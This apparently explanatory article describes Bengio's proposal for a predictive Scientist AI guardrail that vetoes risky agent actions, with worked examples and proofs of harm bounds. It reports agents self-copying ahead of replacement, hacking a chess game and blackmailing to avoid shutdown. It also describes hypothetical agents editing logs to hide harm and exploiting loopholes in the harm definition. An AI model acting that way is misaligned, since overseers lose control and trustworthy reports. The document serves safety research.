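# Non-agentic predictive AI as a guardrail that vetoes risky actions of AI agents

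## How the guardrail works and where the proposal came from

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on computers, sending messages, placing orders and operating machines. A predictive guardrail is a proposed way to keep these actions from doing harm. Before an action is carried out, a second AI system that only estimates probabilities estimates how likely the action is to cause a harm that people have specified beforehand. Ordinary program code blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, proposed the idea in 2023 and has worked on it since with a changing group of colleagues. He calls the system that would supply the estimates Scientist AI. The approach is part of what researchers call AI control, which constrains a system from outside, whereas alignment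 tries to give the system the right values.

The case for checking every action starts from the fact that developers can test a model on only a finite set of cases before release, and a clean result is little evidence about the cases they left out. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (Bengio, 2024) adds that attackers may be more inventive than testers, and that a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A run-time check only has to assess one action in one situation, just before it happens.

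### Agents and predictors

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Agency comes in degrees, and the paper divides it into affordances (the range of actions open to the system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier whose training rewards only accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, since it has no preference about whether the next picture shows a cat. It would acquire a preference of sorts if its designers gave cats twice the weight of everything else.

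A predictor is an AI system that returns probabilities for statements and whose training gives it no outcome to pursue. It can be highly intelligent in the sense above, and it can model agents in detail, including liars. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that uses predictions to influence events. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the predictor to a psychologist, who can study sociopaths without behaving like them. Whether this distinction holds depends on how people use the predictor as well as how they train it. If someone repeatedly asks a predictor what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answers and feeds back the results, they have built an agent out of it.

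An agent may well know whether its action is safe, but asking it is an unreliable check because the answer is one more output of a system that pursues a goal. If "safe" lets the task go ahead and "unsafe" stops it, then training that rewards finished tasks also rewards the answer "safe", whether or not it is true. There is some evidence that agents deceive and cheat when that serves a goal. Bengio cites an experiment in which a model that had information about its coming replacement covertly copied its code to where the new version would run, another in which a model facing defeat at chess hacked the computer to win, and the report on Claude 4, in which the model could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. These examples show that the behaviour can occur but are little guide to how often it does. The possibility is enough reason for a guardrail not to rely on the agent's own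 answer, because the check matters most when the agent's goal conflicts with the user's interest.

An agent with no such tendency can still be confidently wrong. Any dataset fits many causal explanations, which can lead to different predictions. In *AI Scientists*, a May 2023 blog post, Bengio argued that the usual training methods let a network settle implicitly on one explanation and ignore the rest. When such a network forecasts harm, its answer can be fluent and well informed but dangerously one-sided. The remedy is therefore to remove the network's stake in the outcome and, separately, to preserve its uncertainty about which explanation is correct.

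A clever agent might find actions whose harm the predictor fails to detect. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. They leave open whether even that would fully protect against an agent that hides its goals.

### One decision from start to finish

In this invented example, a company tells an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent finds a large directory that nobody has opened for months and proposes to delete it. The directory may be an obsolete duplicate, or it may be the only backup of the company's customer records.

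The delete command goes to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the predictor, instead of straight to the operating system. The scaffold gathers the context, which consists of the instruction, the proposed command, the directory listing and the server's backup log. It then queries the predictor for the probability that the company permanently loses data it has no other copy of, given this context and assuming the command runs. People chose this loss as the harm event, written H, which either happens or does not.

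The predictor returns a single number, say 0.38, with no recommendation. The scaffold compares this number with the veto threshold C, which people have also chosen, say 0.01. Since 0.38 is larger, the scaffold blocks the command. It can then have the agent look for another way to free space, hand the job to a simpler and more restricted system, or ask a human. If the predictor had returned 0.004, the deletion would have gone ahead.

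The guardrail is this whole procedure, which deliberately divides the work. The predictor handles the question of fact, and the people who write H and C set the definition of harm and the level of tolerable risk. The decision is made in code that anyone with access can read. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues adopt the principle that any agency the system needs should be in explicit scaffolding that people can audit, and none of it in the predictor.

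The proposal also makes the predictor stateless, so it carries no memory from one question to the next. This removes one way a hidden plan could persist across many answers, but it also means the scaffold has to supply any relevant history. Suppose the agent deleted the off-site copy ten minutes ago, when that looked harmless because the local directory still existed. The predictor can take this into account only if the scaffold includes the earlier deletion in the context.

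### Where the number comes from

The estimate of 0.38 comes from Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for weighing explanations against evidence. Each explanation, or theory, is a complete hypothesis about how the world produces the data, including how likely harm is after each action. A real system would have to consider a vast number of theories, but two partial ones are enough for the server example. The duplicate theory is that a nightly job copies everything to a second site, so the directory is redundant. The only-copy theory is that this job stopped working at some point and nobody noticed.

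Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before the data come in. The Scientist AI design favours simple theories by making the prior fall exponentially with the length of a theory's description, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. In the example, suppose the duplicate theory starts at 0.90 because working backup jobs are common. The backup log, however, contains no successful copy for the past four months, which would be unusual if the job still worked and quite likely if it had failed. Multiplying each theory's prior by the probability of the evidence under that theory, then rescaling so the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the theory's probability after the data.

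| | Duplicate theory | Only-copy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability of such a log under the theory | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Posterior | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability of H if the deletion runs | 0.001 | 0.95 |

The harm probability averages the last row, with the posteriors as weights: 0.60 × 0.001 + 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.38. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. In symbols, with $\tau$ for a theory, $D$ for the data and $x$ for the context together with the proposed action,

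$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau), \qquad P(H \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H \mid x, \tau, D).$$

The duplicate theory is still the more likely of the two, but a system that relied on that theory alone would have estimated the risk at 0.1 percent and allowed the deletion. Bengio's 2023 post warns about this kind of overconfidence.

New evidence can also lower the estimate. Suppose the scaffold obtains a fresh file listing from the second site, and it matches the directory. If such a listing has a probability of 0.9 under the duplicate theory and 0.01 under the only-copy theory, the posterior of the only-copy theory drops from 0.40 to about 0.007. The harm probability drops to about 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail now allows the same deletion. Many of the actions a guardrail blocks will likewise be harmless but not yet shown to be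 harmless.

A guardrail can combine several theories more cautiously than by averaging them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which member. A vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority, but the highest harm probability on the committee is always at least as high as the right member's. The cautious estimate is based on this idea and uses the harm probability given by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. For the deletion, before the fresh listing arrives, the cautious estimate is 0.95, while averaging gives 0.38. The drawback is that one pessimistic theory can block many harmless actions.

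Whichever number the scaffold uses, a threshold is meaningful only if the predictor is calibrated, which means that events it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. If a calibrated predictor gives many proposed actions a 1 percent probability of harm, about one in a hundred of them would cause it. If the true figure were one in ten, a threshold of 0.01 would allow ten times the risk people had agreed to. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so finding out whether the server's directory is the only copy would not prove the figure of 38 percent wrong either way.

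### From "AI Scientists" to a formal safety case

In Bengio's May 2023 post, the guardrail was a secondary idea. He mainly proposed an AI that would never act. It would read, form theories and publish them, like a physicist who does no experiments, and people would get much of the benefit of AI without first having to solve alignment. A second neural network, taught by the theory-generating one, would answer questions. Bengio called this second network the "AI Agent" because people could use its answers to plan and act, but in the later papers the corresponding component must not be an agent. For cases where people need an AI that acts, the post suggested estimating the probability that major harm would follow each proposed action, and rejecting the action if that probability exceeds a tiny threshold that people choose.

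In a February 2024 post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio moved from averaging over theories to considering the worst case among them. The correct theory must be among those that fit the data, so if none of the plausible theories predicts major harm from an action, the correct one does not either, and the action is safe. This argument requires considering every plausible theory. Bengio sees missing one as the really serious danger, because a neural network that gives a good theory almost no probability will hardly ever generate it, and so the error does not come to light by itself.

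The Bayesian oracle paper followed in August 2024 and appeared at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. Bengio and colleagues turned the committee picture into theorems that give upper bounds on the true probability of harm. The bounds hold with some probability, and only if the true theory has a prior above zero. They tested the bounds on toy problems small enough for exact calculation and left the question of where a system would get its information about harm to future work.

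*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a much longer paper from February 2025, sets out the overall design of Scientist AI without equations. Bengio had already used the name in the February 2024 post. He and his colleagues describe a world model that generates theories and an "inference machine" that uses them to answer questions. They list three uses for the system: as a guardrail, in scientific research, and in helping to design safer AI. In the short term, they propose that developers adapt existing language models to estimate risks, with weaker assurances. In the long term, developers would train a new system from scratch so that it does not inherit human-like drives from imitating human text.

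In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to do this work with a team of more than 15 researchers (LawZero, 2025). Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported that its initial aim was a guardrail for AI agents. The formal safety case came in a paper dated July 14, 2026, in which Bengio and colleagues shift attention from the action to the predictor. They bound the probability that training produces a predictor that would allow serious harm despite the guardrail, given assumptions about the training process and how rare such predictors are. The argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, human misuse, or questions worded to trick the predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the idea behind the approach is to make an AI safe by building honesty into it.

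The proposal resembles several earlier ideas. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed the oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design raises considerable problems of control. Most of that earlier work tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train a system that never develops preferences. Shielding is a similar idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen and colleagues used automated checking of a probabilistic model to keep a learning agent within safety limits. Their method needs a correct model of the environment, while the approach in the Bayesian oracle paper is meant to work without one. The proposal is closest to guaranteed safe AI, a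 family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), define by a world model, a specification of what is unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions against both. The predictive guardrail is one attempt to build the verifier.

### What a working guardrail needs

Several pieces of work remain before the scheme could protect a real server. Bengio included some of them in the list of open problems he published with the Bayesian oracle paper.

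1. People have to define the harm event. "Permanently loses data" sounds clear until someone finds a copy on a former employee's laptop.
2. The system has to compute an estimate that errs on the side of caution while many theories still fit the data, and without treating every far-fetched theory as a reason to stop.
3. Someone has to set the threshold and decide what follows a veto. Doing nothing is not always safe either, since a full disk can bring the server down.
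4. Training has to make the predictor report what is true, which is different from what people would write or like to hear.
5. The same training must not give the predictor goals of its own, or the agent's conflict of interest returns one level up.
6. Developers have to check whether the harm estimates are calibrated, above all for rare disasters, where there are few past cases to count.
7. All this takes computation, and the answer has to arrive before the agent's next step.
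8. Finally, companies have to build the thing and put it in the path of their agents, with no way around it, and accept the delays and refusals that come with it.

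## Defining the harm to be predicted

A predictor cannot estimate the probability of "harm" in general, so people first have to write a statement that will turn out either true or false. In the server example, the statement was that the company permanently loses data it has no other copy of. The statement specifies an outcome (lost data, as opposed to a slow server), a victim (the company) and a period ("permanently"). The period is awkward because nobody can ever finish checking that a loss is permanent. People can check the statement "Within 90 days someone needs the records and cannot get them", but it does not cover an audit that first needs the records on day 91.

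Whether the guardrail vetoes an action can depend on whose harm H describes. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a case from the philosopher Norcross in which five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying. If H is the death of one particular person, its probability is 0.000001, and the guardrail would allow the action under almost any threshold. If H is the death of at least one person, and the risks are independent, its probability is above 99 percent.

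H must be a yes-or-no event because the veto compares its probability with a threshold. People account for severity by choosing how bad an outcome must be to count as harm, for example the loss of more than 1,000 customer records. They can also define several levels of severity and give each its own probability threshold. However, one result in the Bayesian oracle paper also covers graded quantities with an upper limit, such as the expected loss in dollars up to some cap, when the data are drawn independently from a single fixed source.

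### From predicted states to a probability

In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues show one way to build the harm probability from two parts. Write $s$ for the present state, $a$ for the proposed action and $s'$ for a state that might follow. A theory τ gives the probability of each next state, and a separate rule, $P_{\text{harm}}$, gives the probability that a state counts as harmful:

$$P(H=1 \mid s,a,\tau) = \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,P_{\text{harm}}(H=1 \mid s').$$

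Suppose that, under the only-copy theory from the server example, deleting the directory leads to one of three states: the records are gone (0.94), staff recover some of them from the disk (0.02), or staff recover everything (0.04). If the rule gives these states harm probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the total probability of harm is 0.94 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0, or 0.95. Theories can disagree about how likely each state is, because that depends on how the world works. People decide what counts as harm when they set the rule, and they can change it without changing the predictions about what happens to the records.

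The system can learn the rule for when harm occurs from data in which harm is an observed part of the state. Alternatively, a language model that encodes human preferences or constraints could classify each state, though perhaps unreliably. The paper's experiment avoids the problem by defining harm only as a numerical reward exceeding a fixed limit.

### Stating the harm in words

Nobody can write out such a rule for every state of a company's computers, and labelling enough examples by hand is impractical. Bengio and colleagues therefore want people to state H in ordinary language. In their 2026 paper, they require the statement to describe a definite property of the world. "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" meets this requirement, but "Red is the best color" does not, and "The deletion was reckless" probably would not either.

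A statement that passes can still be ambiguous. The proposal is to treat its meaning as another uncertain quantity and include that uncertainty in the predictor's posterior. Suppose the people in charge of the server wrote only "data loss". They may have meant that the records are permanently lost, or that the company cannot access them when it needs them. According to the fresh file listing, the second site almost certainly holds a copy, but assume that restoring it takes three weeks and that there is a 10 percent chance someone needs the records in that time.

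| | Duplicate theory | Only-copy theory | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior after the fresh listing | 0.993 | 0.007 | |
| Harm probability if "loss" means gone for good | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.008 |
| Harm probability if "loss" means out of reach when needed | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.106 |

On the first reading, the estimate is 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the scaffold allows the deletion. If the predictor gives the second reading a probability of 10 percent, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.106, or about 0.018, and the scaffold blocks the command. Any probability above roughly 2 percent for the second reading would be enough to block it. People can then resolve the ambiguity by adding "permanently" to H, which returns the estimate to 0.008.

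Averaging can understate the risk, however. If people meant the second reading, the true risk in their sense is 0.106, about six times the estimate of 0.018, and a threshold of 0.02 would have allowed the deletion. The cautious estimate avoids this by using the worst plausible combination of theory and reading, but it leads to more vetoes based on readings nobody intended.

Both methods fail if the predictor gives the intended reading almost no probability. The 2026 paper rules this out with a condition called semantic coverage, which requires any real ambiguity to remain as uncertainty in the predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues assume that enough suitable data and computation will produce semantic coverage, and propose testing for it with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. How training could teach a predictor what statements mean is a separate problem.

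### What formal definitions of harm would change

Harm usually means an outcome that somebody brought about, but "the patient dies" describes only the outcome. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the difference with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the others, half of whom die. The second cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. A guardrail whose H is "the patient dies" returns 0.2 for both. Comparing each treatment with doing nothing does not distinguish them either, since both reduce the risk of death from 0.5 to 0.2. However, only the second treatment kills patients who would have lived without it.

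Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action. If $U$ is how well the person actually fares and $U_0$ is how well the same person would have fared under the default, the expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; U_0 - U)\right].$$

If the default is no treatment and only survival counts, the first treatment has a harm of 0. The second has a harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without treatment.

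*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead compares the outcome with a default level of well-being. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and some alternative action would have led to a better one. The paper also uses a subtler notion of cause than the simplest counterfactual test. Suppose the server's disk was going to fail at midnight and destroy the directory. Deleting the files at noon does no harm on the simplest test, because they would have been lost anyway. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the disk failure did not destroy the files, which were already gone, and conclude that the deletion caused the loss. Richens and colleagues have an extended definition for such cases.

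The amount of harm measured depends heavily on the choice of default. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and find that the first treatment harms 16 percent of patients and the second 20 percent. They object to using no treatment as the default, because a hospital could then refuse to treat anyone without causing any harm.

Either definition could supply the guardrail's H, for instance "the action causes a loss that the default would have avoided". Such an H would stop the guardrail from blocking a good treatment merely because the patients who receive it are often already dying. Bengio and colleagues commit to neither definition and require only that harm be a yes-or-no event. A counterfactual H makes the prediction harder, though, because outcome statistics alone cannot show which of the patients who died would otherwise have lived. Two theories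 can therefore predict the same recovery rates but different probabilities of harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses a narrower version of this problem, in which a system causes harm if an expert who is wrong with it would have been right without it. Under certain assumptions, observational data are enough to estimate or at least bound the average harm, and so to keep it below a limit the user sets.

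### Harm that occurs and harm that someone records

Theories can also agree on all the data and disagree about what the data are. People learn about lost files from monitoring logs, incident reports and complaints, so a predictor that learns from past cases of harm is learning from records. In the Bayesian oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in this respect. Under the true theory, H means that harm occurred. Under its rival, H means that the recording system registered harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict exactly the same observations, and the ratio of their posteriors never moves from the ratio of their priors:

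$$\frac{P(\text{occurred} \mid D)}{P(\text{recorded} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{occurred})}{P(\text{recorded})}.$$

More data of the same kind therefore cannot favour the true theory. An inaccurate record can even count as evidence for its rival. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of the customer records and then edits the monitoring log so that no loss appears. The log now contains what the rival theory predicted, so Bayes' rule correctly shifts weight, perhaps a great deal, towards that theory. An averaging guardrail will then tend to approve deletions that come with a log edit hiding the loss.

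The paper proposes preventing the first such edit. The cautious estimate uses every theory in the credible set, whose size depends on the parameter α. As α approaches zero, so does the probability that the set excludes either theory before the record fails. If tampering with the record is a harm under the true theory, and that theory predicts that a proposed command would tamper, the cautious estimate is high and the guardrail blocks the command. The record stays intact, and the same reasoning applies to the next action.

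A hypothetical example shows why caution is needed here. Suppose the true theory takes ten more bits to describe than its rival, so its posterior is about 0.001. The true theory assigns the log edit a harm probability of 0.95, and the rival assigns it zero. The average is then about 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail allows the edit. The cautious estimate is 0.95 if α is small enough to include a theory with a thousandth of the weight, but an α that small also includes any far-fetched theory of similar weight.

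People can meet one of the conditions by writing H so that it explicitly includes altering the records. They have less control over whether the true theory is among those considered and whether the record has been reliable so far. Logs also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a full disk causing entries to be dropped. The argument applies only until the first failure, whatever its cause, and in a large organisation that failure may already have happened.

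### When an agent searches for what passes

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult normative question and leave it unresolved. They concede that a choice able to withstand optimization pressure "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". Optimization pressure here means a search for actions that score well on a written criterion. Such a search tends to find actions that meet the criterion as written but violate its intent. If the guardrail needed a definition without such loopholes, the proposal would presuppose a solution to the problem it is meant to help with.

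They reply that H does not need to be perfect, because it affects only the deployed guardrail and their analysis of it. Training aims to make the predictor estimate the posterior probability of statements in general, and never rewards it for making H false. If H is badly worded, the predictor therefore still gives an honest estimate, but for the wrong statement, and people can reword H after an incident. However, the safety argument requires training to give enough weight to questions about H, so H influences which questions the training covers, though not which answers count as correct.

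This reply shows that a bad definition need not compromise the predictor, but the agent can still get around the definition. Suppose H is the permanent loss of data, and the guardrail has just blocked the deletion of the customer records. The agent uploads the directory to a public file-sharing site and proposes the deletion again. Because another copy now exists, the predictor correctly assigns H a low probability, even though the upload has made the customers' details public. The agent need not be malicious, since the scaffold had it look for another way to free space after the veto. A more accurate predictor would not help here, as it would if the agent had found actions whose risk the predictor underestimates.

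The problem gets more serious the harder the agent searches. An agent that tries two or three alternatives will rarely land on a gap in the definition by chance. If developers train the agent with the guardrail in place and reward finished tasks, they also reward it for finding such gaps. The reply is therefore most convincing for a short list of disasters that are hard to cause without meeting the definition. Even then, whether an action counts as harm can depend on how one word is read, such as "meaningfully" in an example from the 2026 paper, which defines escape from oversight as actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system.

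### Slow, shared and contested harms

Some harms develop gradually, with no single moment at which they occur. Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, with H defined as severe harm to a given number of initially healthy users. No single reply is likely to cause that, but months of replies might, if each makes a user slightly more vulnerable. Small risks of sudden harm also add up. If a guardrail blocks actions with a risk above 0.01 and a system takes 100 independent actions with a risk of 0.009 each, the guardrail allows them all, and the chance of at least one harm is about 60 percent. The 2026 paper acknowledges that acceptable steps can add up to a larger effect. Its safety argument therefore needs a further condition on the whole deployment, which developers have to check or assume for each H.

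A single threshold for the number of people harmed can obscure how the harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only members of one poor minority. "More than 500 people suffer harm" is true of both. Beckers and colleagues suggest penalizing policies that harm an identifiable group much more than average, but this requires someone to list the groups in advance. A guardrail would need the same list, with a separate harm event to predict for each group.

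Other harms are contested even when everyone agrees on what happened. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car injures its driver, Bob, by steering into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. The manufacturer argues that the only other option was a worse crash. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, and that he would have avoided both crashes. Beckers and colleagues show that the two sides are using different lists of possible actions, but do not say which is right.

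More evidence about the crash would not settle that either. The method in the 2026 paper can represent contested moral claims as records of who said what, but its accuracy guarantees cover only claims that are definitely true or false. People who want a guardrail against a contested harm therefore have to substitute a definite claim whose probability a predictor can estimate, such as "a year later, most users say that the system harmed them". But this claim is about what users say, so an agent can make it less likely by persuading them as well as by treating them better.

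## Computing a cautious estimate of harm

Once people have written H, the guardrail needs an estimate of the probability of harm to compare with the veto threshold. Averaging over theories gives a sensible estimate, but the true theory may imply a much higher risk. In the Bayesian oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues look for a number that the true probability of harm is unlikely to exceed, even though nobody knows which theory is true.

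The argument starts with a committee of equally well-informed people, one of whom has the right theory. Suppose its four members put the probability that a deletion destroys records at 0.001, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.38, which is less than half the true risk if the fourth member is right. The highest estimate, 0.9, cannot be too low, whichever member is right. This is certain as long as the right theory is on the committee.

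In practice, the data support some theories better than others, and there are far too many theories to use them all. If the guardrail used every computer program that could have produced the data, at least one would predict disaster for almost any action, and the guardrail would block nearly everything. It therefore has to leave out theories with little support, and the true theory may be among them. Most of the mathematics concerns how likely the true theory is to be left out.

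### Four theories about one directory

Suppose the agent from the server example now proposes to delete a different directory, and the predictor has four theories about that directory's backup. Each theory $\tau$ has posterior probability $w(\tau)$, and $h(\tau)$ is the probability of harm if $\tau$ is true and the deletion runs.

| Theory | Posterior $w$ | Harm probability $h$ | Product $w \times h$ |
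|---|---|---|---|
| Intact copy: the second site holds everything | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Late copy: the second site is a day behind | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Partial copy: the backup job skips large files | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.024 |
| Lost key: nobody can decrypt the copies | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The products add up to 0.0387, which is the posterior predictive. If the company has set the veto threshold C at 0.05 for this kind of data, a guardrail that uses this average allows the deletion. More than half of the 0.0387 comes from the partial-copy theory, which has only 4 percent of the weight.

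Whether 0.0387 is the right number depends on what people want the threshold to limit. If 1,000 directories were in this position and the posteriors were accurate, about 700 would have an intact copy, 250 a late one, 40 a partial one and 10 a copy nobody can decrypt. Deleting all 1,000 would destroy records in about 39 cases, fewer than the 50 that a threshold of 0.05 permits. The average is therefore suitable if the threshold is meant to limit losses over many such cases. For this directory, though, the risk depends on which theory is true. If the backup job skips large files, the risk is 0.6, more than 15 times the average.

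### When observations are independent

The mathematics is simplest when every observation comes independently from one fixed distribution. The nightly backup log would be an example if the job had the same chance of success every night and no night affected the next. A theory then only has to give a probability $P_\tau(z)$ to each possible observation $z$. After $t$ observations, Bayes' rule gives its posterior as

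$$w_t(\tau) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(z_1)\,P_\tau(z_2)\cdots P_\tau(z_t).$$

Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior of the true theory, $\tau^*$, then converges to one (their Proposition 3.1). They assume that the true theory has a prior above zero, that no two theories make identical predictions, and that the theories are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. So, with probability one, there is some number of observations, $N$, after which the true theory always has the highest posterior.

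The reason is that the true theory gains on each rival on average. Suppose the backup job really succeeds on 90 percent of nights, while a rival theory puts the figure at 60 percent. Each success multiplies the odds of the true theory against its rival by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which is a larger change but happens on only one night in ten. The average gain in the logarithm of the odds is

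$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\log\frac{P_{\tau^*}(z)}{P_\tau(z)} = 0.9\ln 1.5 + 0.1\ln 0.25 \approx 0.23$$

per night. Statisticians call this quantity the relative entropy. It is above zero for any rival that makes different predictions. A rival that starts out 100 times as likely as the true theory typically loses its lead after about 20 nights.

This explains why the true theory overtakes any one rival, but there may be infinitely many rivals. To cover them all at once, the proof uses Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem that if someone draws the true theory at random from the prior, the posterior converges to it with probability one. There may be exceptional theories to which the posterior would not converge, but their combined prior must be zero. When the theories are countable, a theory with a prior above zero therefore cannot be an exception. The argument fails for uncountable sets, such as all possible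 success rates between 0 and 1, where each exact value can have a prior of zero.

A bound on harm follows in a few lines (Proposition 3.3). The guardrail finds the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. After $N$ observations the true theory has the highest posterior, so $w_t(\tau^*) \ge w_t(\tilde\tau)$, and therefore

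$$w_t(\tau^*)\,h_t(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w_t(\tilde\tau)\,h_t(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w_t(\tau^*)\,h_t(\tau^*).$$

The second inequality holds because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $w_t(\tau^*)$ gives $h_t(\tau^*) \le h_t(\tilde\tau)$, so the true probability of harm is no higher than the estimate.

For the directory, the partial-copy theory has the largest product, 0.024. The guardrail therefore uses that theory's harm probability, 0.6, as its estimate and blocks the deletion, which averaging would have allowed. Using the product itself as the estimate would be a mistake here, because 0.024 is even lower than the average.

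This result is weakened by the fact that nobody knows $N$, and the data do not show whether the guardrail has passed it. If the lost-key theory is true, the real risk is 0.9 and the estimate of 0.6 is too low. This does not contradict the proposition, because a true theory with a posterior of 0.01 has not yet permanently become the most probable one. After $N$, the guardrail could use the most probable theory, which would be the true one and would give the exact risk. The largest-product rule is more useful as a hedge before $N$, although the proposition gives no guarantee there.

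### When each observation depends on the past

An agent's data are not independent, since deleting a directory changes what later logs contain and the agent changes its behaviour as it learns. Bengio and colleagues therefore also consider theories that assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations, with no restriction on how the future depends on the past. The true theory is then no longer guaranteed to end up with the highest posterior. Suppose two theories disagree about the first entry in a log and agree about everything after it. No later entry can favour either one, so the ratio of their posteriors stays fixed after the first entry.

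It is still possible to show that the true theory is unlikely to lose much of its weight. The argument comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, who used it for a program that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. It follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior,

$$W_t = \frac{1}{w_t(\tau^*)},$$

which rises when the true theory loses ground and falls when it gains.

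Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.25, so $W$ is 4. The true theory assigns a 20 percent chance to an error appearing in tonight's log, while the average across its rivals, weighted by their posteriors, is 60 percent. If the error appears, the true theory's posterior drops to 0.10 and $W$ rises to 10. If not, the posterior rises to 0.40 and $W$ falls to 2.5. Because the theory is true, the actual chance of an error is 20 percent, so the expected value of $W$ tomorrow is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, the same as today.

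This is not a coincidence of the numbers. By Bayes' rule, after an observation $z$ the new value of $W$ is the probability that all theories together gave to $z$, divided by the true theory's share of that probability:

$$W_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_\tau w_t(\tau)\,P_\tau(z \mid D_t)}{w_t(\tau^*)\,P_{\tau^*}(z \mid D_t)},$$

where $D_t$ stands for the first $t$ observations. To get the expected value, multiply by the true probability of each $z$, which is $P_{\tau^*}(z \mid D_t)$, and add up. That factor cancels the one in the denominator, leaving

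$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid D_t] = \frac{1}{w_t(\tau^*)} \sum_{z:\,P_{\tau^*}(z \mid D_t)>0}\;\sum_\tau w_t(\tau)\,P_\tau(z \mid D_t) \;\le\; W_t.$$

The double sum is at most one because it adds up probabilities. It falls below one if some rival theories assign positive probability to observations that the true theory rules out. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises in expectation, whatever has happened so far.

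In 1939 Jean Ville proved that if a supermartingale cannot go below zero, the chance that it ever reaches some level $\lambda$ is at most its expected starting value divided by $\lambda$. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price behaves like $W$, so that nobody can expect to profit by holding it. Suppose someone buys the share and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 20 times what they paid. The chance of this is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise they would make money on average.

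At the start, $W$ is one divided by the true theory's prior. Choosing $\lambda = 1/(\delta P(\tau^*))$ in Ville's inequality gives Proposition 4.2:

$$\Pr\left(\inf_t\, w_t(\tau^*) < \delta\,P(\tau^*)\right) \le \delta.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. If the prior is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the posterior ever falls below 0.005.

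The 5 percent chance of losing the true theory applies to the entire sequence of checks, however long it runs. This matters because a guardrail may check thousands of actions a day. If each check carried its own 5 percent chance, the guardrail would soon lose the true theory.

No better limit is possible without further assumptions. Take again two theories that disagree only about the first log entry. The true theory has a prior of 0.1 and assigns an error there a probability of 5 percent, while the other assigns it 100 percent. If the error occurs, which happens 5 percent of the time, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.0055 and stays there, just above the limit of 0.005.

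### From the posterior to a bound on harm

Knowing that the true theory keeps a certain minimum weight is enough to bound the risk. Multiply and divide the true probability of harm by the true theory's posterior, then replace the posterior in the denominator with its minimum:

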